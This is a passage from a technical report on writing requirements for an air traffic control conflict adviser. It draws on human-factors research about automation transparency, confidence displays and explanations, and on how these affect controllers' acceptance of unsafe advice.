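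The performance requirement is harder to set. The operator model gave a provisional threshold of about 80 per cent, but only for controllers who had first chosen a safe turn themselves. Applying the threshold to all controllers probably makes the requirement stricter, because those who chose an unsafe turn are less likely to spot another unsafe one. But it also means controllers don't have to state a choice before they see the advice, a step they wouldn't take at work.

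The requirement also needs a limit on rejecting safe turns. In the first test, controllers rejected 20 of 900, or 2.2 per cent. The team might allow 5 per cent. At the test's error rate, controllers would then catch 35 more unsafe turns in every 1,000 and reject only 25 more safe ones. At work, where one turn in 500 is unsafe, controllers performing at the same rates would reject about 40 more safe turns for each additional unsafe one they caught. If each rejection takes 20 seconds of extra work, that is about 13 minutes per additional unsafe turn caught, which seems reasonable. With a limit of 20 per cent, it would be nearly an hour and a half.

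The test must also contain more than one kind of error. Suppose a quarter of the unsafe turns lead into storms, which the distances don't reveal, and controllers still catch only 45 per cent of those. They would then have to catch about 92 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. The distance display is unlikely to achieve this alone, so the team will probably need another feature requirement for storms. (How many controllers the test needs is a separate calculation.)

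### When requirements conflict

Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers and held two workshops with experts. They listed 57 system qualities that explainability may improve or harm, and argued that teams must find and resolve the trade-offs during requirements analysis. This is more pressing when teams borrow requirements. McDermott and colleagues warn that their own general requirements may contradict each other. For example, one requires showing the automation's goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities, while another requires displays that people can scan quickly.

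The adviser has the same problem. It lists up to three turns for each conflict, so the first draft requires up to six distances per conflict. With four conflicts at once, the controller would face up to 24 numbers when there is least time to read them.

The team should first check whether both requirements must be fully met at the same time. The controller needs the distances for the first-ranked turn immediately, but can point to another turn to see its distances. This cuts the display from 24 numbers to 8.

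If a conflict remains, the performance requirement can help settle it. The team sets the minimum for safety, then chooses the version with the lowest workload that meets it. Suppose controllers reject 86 per cent of unsafe turns and rate their workload at 70 out of 100 with all 24 numbers, and reject 82 per cent and rate it at 55 with eight. Both versions meet the minimum, so the team chooses eight. If controllers rejected only 74 per cent with eight, below the minimum, the team would have to keep the extra information and reduce workload elsewhere, perhaps by listing fewer turns. If no version met the minimum in heavy traffic, the team would have to write a requirement restricting the adviser to lighter traffic.

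Choosing the minimum is a judgement about risk, and the people responsible for safety should make it before they see the results. Diagrams can help them compare the options. Softgoal graphs, which show how goals support or undermine one another, helped some Daimler Truck participants reason about trade-offs. However, the participants found the graphs complex and hard to manage without a stable understanding of the system.

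### Recording the link to the evidence

For each requirement, the team records the evidence, the reasoning and the decisions along with the final wording. All the adviser's entries are illustrative.

| Record | Feature requirement F1 | Performance requirement P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Controllers accepted 55 of 100 unsafe turns, and rarely measured the third aircraft's distance when they did | The same test, and the operator model's provisional threshold |
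| Presumed cause | Measuring is too slow; or controllers overlook the aircraft | Controllers lack the information to judge a turn in time |
| Differences from work | Less traffic, more time, more errors | The same, plus only one kind of error |
| Need | To know how close a turn brings the aircraft to any other | To catch unsafe turns without losing the benefit of safe ones |
| Conflict settled | Distances for other turns appear only on request | Safe-turn rejections may rise from 2.2 to 5 per cent |
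| Acceptance criterion | 200 replayed conflicts: both distances within one second every time, and 99 per cent of distances within 0.2 nautical miles | Simulator test T1: experienced and new controllers, 20 aircraft, two to four minutes to decide, one turn in 10 unsafe, several kinds of error |
| Linked to | P1, which it supports | F1 and the storm requirement, which support it |

The record shows what to reconsider when something changes. If a new data feed supplied a planned route for every aircraft, the ranking would no longer leave out the third aircraft for that reason, and the team could test whether F1 was still worth the space on the display. If controllers saw the distances in test T1 and still accepted the unsafe turns, slow measuring would be an unlikely cause, and the team would turn to the other explanation on record. Until then, the two requirements read:

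- **F1.** When the adviser ranks a turn first, the adviser shall display the predicted closest distance with and without that turn within one second.
- **P1.** In simulator test T1, controllers using the adviser shall reject at least 80 per cent of its unsafe first-ranked turns and no more than 5 per cent of its safe ones.

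## Requirements for transparency

F1 shows the controller two distances. The adviser could show much more without being asked, such as its reasons, the age of its data or a confidence score. Each addition takes up space and reading time, so the team needs to know which ones help controllers reject unsafe turns and which only make the adviser more convincing.

### The three-level model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an automated system reveals about itself. Level 1 covers the system's goals and actions, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the results it projects and how uncertain they are. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) expresses the levels as three questions.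 The table applies these questions to the adviser, with illustrative numbers.

| Level | Question | Display for a safe turn | Display when the adviser's ranking has left out a third aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it trying to do? | Keep the pair five miles apart: turn the northern aircraft 20 degrees right | The same |
| 2 | Why? | Widest gap of the three turns; checked against all 11 other aircraft | Widest gap of the three turns; checked against 10 of 11 other aircraft |
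| 3 | What should I expect? | Closest distance 3 miles without the turn, 8 with it (7 to 9 if the pilot turns early or late) | Closest distance 3 miles without the turn, 2 with it (1 to 3 if the pilot turns early or late) |

Level 1 shows the controller no sign of the error. At level 2, the stated reason is true in both cases, and only the count of checked aircraft reveals the error. Level 3 shows the error clearly, but only because F1 counts every aircraft on the radar.

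Experiments usually add the levels cumulatively, but the model doesn't imply that an operator always needs all three. Sadler and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected result, and that reading the reasons could delay the decision.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the experiments on SAT and thought it premature to call the model validated. Results were mostly weak for workload and sparse for situation awareness. Researchers had also put different information at the same level, even within the laboratory that created the model. Two teams could therefore meet the requirement "The adviser shall provide level 2 transparency" with different displays. To be testable, the requirement has to name the information the adviser must provide.

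*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023) divides the information differently. It starts from an analysis of navigators' thinking and uses separate layers for what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. The layer for perceived information is useful for the adviser because its worst errors begin with an aircraft or storm missing from its data.

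### Accepting and rejecting advice

Much of the evidence on how transparency affects reliance comes from laboratory tasks with uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, all of which could change with rain or other conditions. An aid recommended one vehicle, and the students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was wrong in a quarter of the missions.

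In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations as bar charts, with a symbol for each condition the aid had taken into account.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
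| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. The students made about four more correct decisions per 100 missions with the fuller display, nearly all of them by accepting right advice. Judged by P1, the display would have done almost nothing to reduce unsafe turns.

The way the display showed errors may explain this. When the aid overlooked a condition, the symbol for it was missing from the chart, so the students had to notice an absence, just as controllers had to notice one unmarked aircraft among twenty. The experiment didn't include a display that highlighted the omission, so this explanation is a guess, but the adviser's team can test it.

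Other studies found the same pattern. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports that people accepted 94 per cent of right advice with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium transparency, but how often they rejected wrong advice did not change overall. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but did not affect how much wrong advice participants accepted, which was 71 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

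In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, instructing them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not specify which part of the display to check, and it did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with transparency. Transparency again improved both accuracy and speed.

### Confidence displays

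About half of Tatasciore and colleagues' students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, which matched the aid's accuracy. The labels made no overall difference to any outcome, although the students clearly used them. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its right advice (91 per cent, compared with 87) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64 per cent, compared with 74).

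The confidence labels also had little room to improve the students' decisions. In practice missions without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. If they had no way to check a recommendation, they would do best to follow the aid when it was 90 per cent accurate and ignore it when it was 60 per cent accurate, which would give them about 86.5 per cent correct decisions. Students without the labels already managed about 84 per cent.

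Confidence information was much more useful in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on pilots' responses to icing. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the advice was right 89 per cent of the time when confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low, and the confidence information reduced overreliance. But pilots commonly rejected all the low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

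Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence percentages in a simple ship-steering task with 56 students, half of whom saw the percentages. In 40 encounters with another ship, an aid recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. Overall, the two groups followed about the same share of the recommended turns (75 and 72 per cent). Students accepted 61 per cent of the wrong ones with the percentages and 51 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

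The percentages understated how much the aid's accuracy varied:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turns that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65 to 69% | 59% |
| Medium | 70 to 74% | 73% |
| Low | 75 to 80% | 100% |

A student who saw 78 per cent could not know that advice with that rating was never wrong. The students also received a score after each encounter, and they followed the aid less on difficult encounters whether or not they saw the percentages. The result is therefore evidence against a compressed confidence scale in a task with immediate feedback. It is weaker evidence about a well-calibrated display for controllers, who may never find out that a turn they rejected would have been safe.

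### Explaining the aid beforehand

Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment provided transparency in the instructions instead of on the screen. Before starting, 72 students learned that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, which normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The students followed 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study in which the aid ignored the regulations. The researchers also report that acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

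This comparison is weak because the participants were different and the aid's calculation had changed along with the instructions. The paper also gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63 per cent elsewhere, which would leave no improvement. A briefing is still a sensible place for facts that don't change from one conflict to the next, because it takes no attention from the controller during the conflict, but the experiment does not show that a briefing improves reliance.

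### Navigators, pilots and nuclear operators

Experienced operators may use the same information differently from students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, and it kept complex traffic from reducing their comprehension. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning.

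The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study became faster with more information, probably because it saved them calculations. The navigators, by contrast, had to read the reasoning as well as the decision. This suggests that the adviser will save a controller time if it shows a calculated distance, but slow the controller down if it shows a paragraph of reasons.

Sadler and colleagues studied 12 airline pilots who chose airports for diverted aircraft. The pilots always had access to the underlying data, and the display added the chance of a successful landing, either alone or with the reasons for it. With more transparency, the pilots trusted the aid more, checked its recommendations less and agreed with it more often. The recommendation was always the best option the aid's algorithm could find, so agreeing was harmless. If the adviser's display had the same effect, controllers would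 also check the unsafe turns less.

Another problem with percentages is that a bare figure could mean either the chance that the recommended option will succeed or the chance that the advice is right. On the pilots' display, the best available airport sometimes offered only a 55 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt, and the pilot should still have chosen it. A low chance of success therefore does not mean that the advice is likely to be wrong.

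*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear power crews in a full plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, and the crews appeared to perform better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear. The third experiment changed both the automation's role and the way it appeared on screen, so the cause of the different result is uncertain. The adviser falls between these cases because it proposes whole solutions but leaves the controller to act on them, so its designers can't assume that either result will carry over.

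In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) designed 20 pieces of information and 14 visual prototypes for drone traffic near airports, then surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts. Respondents considered transparency essential, especially when the automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred information about the traffic and the system's plans ("operational transparency") to information about how the algorithm works ("engineering transparency"). These opinions about prototypes can guide what to test, but they can't show that any display improves decisions.

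### Why the pooled results disagree

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) statistically combined the results of several experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* and found that transparency was beneficial. The size of the benefit is less clear, because Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, first describe the effect on accuracy as large and later as small to medium. They also report that transparency increased situation awareness and dependence on the automation.

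In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in one analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because an inconclusive average, like MAHALO's null result, does not rule out a benefit. Suppose ten experiments have an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, but their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.09 to 0.49. A worthwhile benefit would remain quite possible, even though the interval includes zero.

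Whether a display appears to improve performance also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a new display makes people accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice but reject 5 points less of the wrong advice. If three-quarters of the advice is right, overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If half is right, it doesn't change. If one turn in 500 is unsafe, as in the adviser's control room, accuracy rises by almost 5 points, but controllers let more unsafe turns through. A meta-analysis that pools overall accuracy could count this display as an improvement, while one with more studies of error detection could find no improvement.

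*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found promising effects of transparency when people responded to proposals or supervised a system. The results varied with the task, the kind of system and how well the display integrated the new information. In MAHALO, controllers also responded to proposals, but transparency had no significant main effect.

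The word "transparency" covers very different designs. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the forms of transparency in Sargent's meta-analysis included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm. The adviser's team can't use an average over these to decide which one to build. They are better off asking what each piece of information would let a controller notice, and then testing whether controllers notice it.

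### Content

The evidence best supports information that does a calculation the operator would otherwise have to do, as long as most of the advice is right. F1 fits that description. For the unsafe turns, the team needs something that makes an omission visible, so it adopts the highlight from the earlier revision and replaces the vague word "near" with a distance:

- **F2.** If the adviser has not checked a proposed turn against an aircraft within ten nautical miles of the turn's path, then the adviser shall highlight that aircraft.

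Neither F1 nor F2 reveals a storm. Zou and Borst describe a way of presenting information that draws the limits of the situation directly on the map. For instance, a display can show a drone's remaining battery as the area it can still reach. A controller could judge a turn against the weather in the same way:

- **F3.** When the adviser ranks a turn first, the adviser shall draw the turn's path over the storm cells on the radar display.

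F3 works only for storms in the adviser's data, so old weather data still needs to be marked. Both requirements are inferences from how earlier displays failed, and both need to be tested in a simulator with unsafe turns.

Controllers also have to know whether the adviser is working. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down without any display of what it was doing. Faulty sensors triggered it in two fatal accidents, and the pilots fought a system they could not see. Yet the researchers don't conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves many lives. Visibility matters most when the operator may have to step in, as a controller must if the adviser stops looking for conflicts. A failed adviser may be unable to report its own failure, so this requirement applies to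 the radar display:

- **F4.** If the adviser stops checking for conflicts, then the radar display shall show "Adviser off" within two seconds.

### Amount

The navigators' slower comprehension and controllers' preferences are both reasons to keep the adviser's reasoning off the screen during urgent conflicts. Zou and Borst report that the controllers in ARTIMATION were short of time and so preferred the simplest display, which showed only the solution and how to carry it out. They thought the fuller displays would be useful in initial training but should be hidden, though still accessible, during real operations.

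- **F5.** The adviser shall display its reasons for ranking a turn only when the controller asks for them.

This requirement suits conflicts that leave two to four minutes to decide. The adviser can show everything in training or in a review after a shift. The preference for less information does not justify removing F1 or F2, because controllers who like a plain display may still miss the third aircraft on it. The team should drop F5 if controllers reject more unsafe turns within the time limit when the adviser always shows the reasons.

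### Timing

F1 allows the adviser one second to display the distances. If the turn itself appears immediately, a quick controller could accept it before the distances or the highlight arrive. None of these experiments tested such a delay, but the remedy is cheap:

- **F6.** The adviser shall display a proposed turn only when it can display the F1 distances and any F2 highlight at the same time.

F6 applies to information that could change the decision. Facts that hold for every conflict, such as which factors the adviser considers, should be taught in training. Pharmer and colleagues provide only weak evidence for briefing people beforehand, so the team should check in the simulator that controllers remember those facts when a conflict arises.

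### Display of reliability

A reliability display is most useful when it separates advice that is better than the operator's own judgement from advice that is worse. In the earlier illustration, weather may separate the two. The adviser's first-ranked turn was safe 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent near storms (90 per cent overall), while controllers alone chose a safe turn 85 per cent of the time. If controllers followed the adviser in clear weather and their own judgement near storms, they would choose a safe turn in about 94 per cent of conflicts without checking any proposals. This assumes that they are also right 85 per cent of the time near storms, where they may do worse.

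A single percentage does not show the cause of the uncertainty, so the display should state the cause. This is a design judgement, since none of these experiments compared displays that state the cause with displays that give only a percentage.

- **F7.** While a storm cell is within ten nautical miles of a proposed turn's path, the adviser shall display "Less reliable: near storm" beside that turn.

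The team must first confirm that the label marks a real difference. It could replay 1,000 turns with the label and 1,000 without, and keep F7 only if the labelled turns are safe less often than controllers' own choices near storms. With 1,000 turns, an observed rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The simulator test must also analyse turns without a label separately. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was highly confident, and controllers could take a missing label as a sign that the turn is safe. Suppose the label raises their rejections of unsafe turns near storms from 75 to 85 per cent but lowers them in clear weather, where no label appears, from 82 to 70 per cent. The label would then have moved the overreliance to the conditions where controllers least expect an error, and the team should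 remove it or find another way to show the adviser's limits.

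## Requirements for explanation

F5 keeps the adviser's reasons off the screen until the controller asks for them, but it doesn't specify what the answer should contain. In the hypothetical test, the adviser answered that the turn left the widest gap, which was true but gave no hint of the third aircraft. A better answer would tell the controller what they need to know, in a form they can check before they have to decide.

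### The SAFE-AI framework

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations by the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 explanations cover what the AI did, including the data it took in and the result it produced, and Level 2 explanations cover why it did so. Level 3 explanations cover what it will do next, what it would do in different circumstances, and what would have to change for it to produce another result.

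The levels resemble those of the SAT model, but level 3 differs. In SAT it covers the results the system expects, such as a gap of eight miles after the turn, while in SAFE-AI it covers the AI's own behaviour. A controller might ask what the adviser would propose if the southern aircraft climbed, or what would have to change for the left turn to rank first. Knowing why the adviser prefers the right turn doesn't necessarily answer either question.

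Few operators need every explanation, so the framework uses goal-directed task analysis to choose among them. One worked example has an engineer and a scientist overseeing the same planetary rover. The engineer needs to know how much battery charge each activity would leave, and the scientist needs to know how the rover would classify a rock in different light. For the air traffic controller, the decision about which aircraft should turn, and which way, might produce three questions:

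- Level 1: which aircraft and storms did the adviser take into account?
- Level 2: why did it rank the right turn above the left?
- Level 3: would it still propose this turn if the southern aircraft climbed?

The framework also suggests a test in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments and asks the operator about the AI's behaviour, for example which aircraft the adviser left out. A correct answer shows that the information reached the controller, but not that the controller will reject the turn. Sanneman and Shah add that workload should limit how much the AI explains and how often. This guidance helps a team decide what to explain, but it doesn't establish which form of explanation leads to better decisions.

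### Five types of explanation

Each kind of question in a question bank suits a different type of explanation. The table gives illustrative answers for a case in which the adviser has ranked a right turn first and its ranking has left out a third aircraft.

| Question and type | The adviser's answer | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted most? (feature importance) | "Gap between the pair 70%, short delay 20%, distance from storms 10%" | A badly weighted factor, such as too little weight on storms | The third aircraft, which has no weight because it was never an input |
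| Has this happened before? (similar cases) | "Controllers turned right in 46 of 50 similar conflicts" | Past cases that differ in an obvious way, such as clear weather in all 50 | The third aircraft, because the adviser judges similarity without it |
| What if? (counterfactual) | "Without that aircraft, the ranking would be the same" | That the third aircraft played no part | The same fact, if the controller asks about a different aircraft |
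| What principle did it follow? (rule) | "Turn the aircraft with more room" | A rule that doesn't suit the situation | A sound rule applied to incomplete data |
| What is it based on? (stated evidence) | "10 of 11 other aircraft; weather from 14:02" | Missing or old data | A poor ranking based on complete data |

Feature importance, similar cases and rules all describe how the adviser reasoned from the data it had. If relevant data was missing, these explanations can make a dangerous turn look well supported. Stated evidence reveals missing data most directly, but it would be useless if the adviser had all the data and gave storms too little weight. The team should therefore list the adviser's likely errors before choosing a type of explanation. It can then run a simulated evaluation with a learning algorithm to check whether each candidate explanation contains enough information to expose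 those errors.

The rule may also be wrong in exactly the unusual cases where a controller would ask for it, because a machine-learning model ranks the turns and a short rule can only approximate what the model does.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) distinguishes between explaining an algorithm and making sure that the person and the algorithm share an understanding of the state of the world. This distinction is useful for omissions such as the missing aircraft, which is a problem of shared understanding. F1 and F2 address it by showing the controller the traffic, without explaining the ranking model.

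### Explanations that increased agreement

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In a task like that, an explanation can improve decisions simply by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

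Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. One version of the aid gave a recommendation and a confidence score. Other versions added an explanation. For the reviews, they highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer.

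On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when the AI showed its confidence score, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. In all three tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did, even when a person had chosen the highlights. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

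On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes here were easy to spot, and that participants, who received feedback after each review, may have learned to rely on it less. Controllers rarely get such feedback.

The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, but their final decisions were not significantly better. If the adviser explained its second-ranked turn, controllers might likewise become warier of its advice without making better choices.

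### Prompts to think before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that because evaluating each explanation takes effort, people instead form a general idea of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly. If so, a better explanation won't help unless something makes people think about it. The paper borrows a remedy from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

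In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In two versions of the task, the AI's suggestions appeared immediately, with explanations giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. One of these versions also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In three other versions, people had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing the same suggestions and explanations.

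The delayed versions significantly reduced overreliance compared with the immediate ones, though people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater, on average, for people who enjoy mental effort.

Every delayed version included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people studied the explanation more carefully or just gave more weight to their own ideas. If the delay alone produces the effect, the team could use a delay in the adviser without writing any explanations.

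A 30-second wait would also take a quarter of the time available in a two-minute conflict. Asking controllers to choose a turn first is more practical, but only in training or when traffic is light. Asking them to choose first conflicts with MAHALO's untested guideline that advice should come before the operator has decided.

### How much of an explanation people read

Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction also has a drawback. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. The AI was right for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student counted towards the prediction, presented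 as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's prediction, which is about as good as the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so asking people to decide first could increase underreliance.

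The text explanations were persuasive, but they did little to help people without previous experience of AI tell right answers from wrong ones. Those participants switched to the AI's answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. They also tested the text in a later round than the highlights, with a differently built AI, so the comparison between the two formats is weaker than it would seem from their identical content.

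Participants spent less than five seconds reading the AI's advice in 45 per cent of cases, and took only about half as long when it agreed with them as when it did not. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. The instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

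This means an explanation on request will seldom reveal an error that the controller shares with the adviser. A controller who has overlooked the third aircraft will probably agree with the unsafe turn and have no reason to ask about it. F1 and F2 must therefore stay on the display even if the adviser gives excellent answers.

### A heat map tested with controllers

The online tasks required little expertise. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested a visual explanation on 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. ARTIMATION also had 11 controllers and 10 students, so this paper is probably a fuller report of the same experiment and not a second source of support.

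An algorithm generated many possible sets of flight paths and selected the best based on how long any conflicts lasted, the length of the routes and the number of turns. The plain display showed the chosen solution, the instructions to give and the closest distance between the aircraft. The heat map also showed the other paths the algorithm had explored. Green marked areas where an aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red marked areas where it would come closer. A controller could use the map to see whether an aircraft might turn left instead of right, or how long it could wait before turning.

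Brain recordings indicated lower workload with the heat map (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use it (p = 0.048). Their ratings of how the tool would affect their work did not differ significantly between the displays. The evidence for the two benefits is weak because the researchers tested four main measures on 21 people, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

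In interviews, the experienced controllers worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hold their attention too long, which helps explain the preference for a simple display behind F5. The experiment measured workload and opinions, but not whether anyone rejected a bad solution. A heat map might even make some errors harder to catch, because if the algorithm left out an aircraft, the space around it could appear green.

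Cartocci and colleagues also describe earlier research in which controllers found explanations most valuable when they had to document a decision or when the AI disagreed with them. When it agreed, explanations were often unnecessary. This fits the reading times in the student task and has the same drawback, since the controller and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

### Poorly matched or simply persuasive?

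Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to prevent overreliance. One view is that they are badly matched to the task or take too much effort to check. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues that explanations often don't fit how experts reason, and proposes designing them around the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. Her framework draws on research literature and workshops with interface designers, so it still needs a comparative test. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* provides some experimental support. People diagnosing spacecraft faults did worse when the evidence was uncertain, but more advanced explanations improved their performance especially in those cases.

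The other view is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. The results from the beer reviews and logic questions support this, as do those from participants without AI experience in the student task. If so, improving an explanation could increase overreliance.

Because experiments contain so many errors, it is easy to underestimate how much time controllers would spend checking per error at work. Suppose a controller takes 20 seconds to read and check a reason. In a test where one turn in ten is unsafe, the controller spends 200 seconds checking for each unsafe turn. At work, where one in 500 is unsafe, the figure is nearly three hours. A controller who stops reading the reasons is responding sensibly to that workload. If each check took two seconds, the total at work would be about 17 minutes.

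The results for the delayed versions show that people can resist wrong advice even when the explanation stays the same, which is evidence against the idea that persuasion always wins. But those versions changed when people saw the advice as well as how much they thought about it. The book reviews suggest that easily spotted errors can outweigh persuasion, although feedback may have helped there. To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to vary the cost of checking while keeping the facts the same, and include an explanation with no useful facts at all. For the adviser, the team could compare four versions:

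| Answer to "why this turn?" | Unsafe turns accepted (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| No answer available | 55 of 100 |
| Empty: "This is the best available turn" | 62 of 100 |
| Paragraph that mentions the aircraft left out | 60 of 100 |
| Short answer with the same fact, and a circle around the aircraft | 25 of 100 |

To make the comparison fair, the adviser would show each answer automatically. The difference between the first two rows measures persuasion, since the empty answer adds nothing to check. The difference between the last two rows measures the effort of checking. With these results, both accounts would be right, but the effort of checking would matter more to the design. If the short answer did no better than the paragraph, the persuasion account would look much stronger.

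The existing evidence is consistent with both effects. It gives the team good reason to make answers easy to check, but no reason to assume that an answer is always better than none.

### Reasons written by a language model

Suppose the team adds a large language model so that controllers can ask questions in their own words. The ranking model still chooses the turns, and the language model writes the reasons. Its answers might be fluent and plausible but unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe what determined the ranking.

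Faithfulness is different from being right about the traffic. "Widest gap of the three" was a faithful reason for an unsafe turn. "This turn avoids the storm to the east" could be true but unfaithful, if the storm had no weight in the ranking model. The controller would then think the adviser had considered the weather, and might trust it near the next storm.

A controller can't detect this by reading the answer, but engineers can test for it by removing the storm from the recorded data, running the ranking model again and comparing the scores. If the turn's score barely changes, the storm was probably not the reason. They should compare scores and not just ranks, because a turn can stay in first place after losing one of its advantages. The test is less reliable when two factors can substitute for each other. If two storms block the same route, removing either one may change nothing, even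 though together they decided the ranking.

If the answer cites a written procedure, the procedure must exist, contain what the answer attributes to it and apply to the conflict. Spillner and colleagues have the impression, from their own use of language models, that people often notice that a source is present without considering its content. They didn't measure this, but it fits their finding that most participants didn't read a hidden instruction. A controller with two minutes won't open a manual. Displaying the relevant sentence would make the check much quicker, though an expert must still confirm beforehand that such sentences support the answers.

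Sometimes an answer visibly contradicts the display, for example by giving a closest distance of eight miles while F1 shows two. This is useful because a controller can spot the contradiction without knowing how either model works. If the team had the language model revise its answers to match the ranking, that could hide the error without fixing it. It would be better to flag the contradiction to the controller and record it for the engineers. An answer that agrees with the display may still be wrong, since both figures may come from the same faulty data.

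For common questions, the simplest solution is to use a fixed sentence filled in with values from the ranking model instead of generated reasons. It is less flexible but easier to verify, and engineers can test every form of the sentence.

### What the adviser's answers must do

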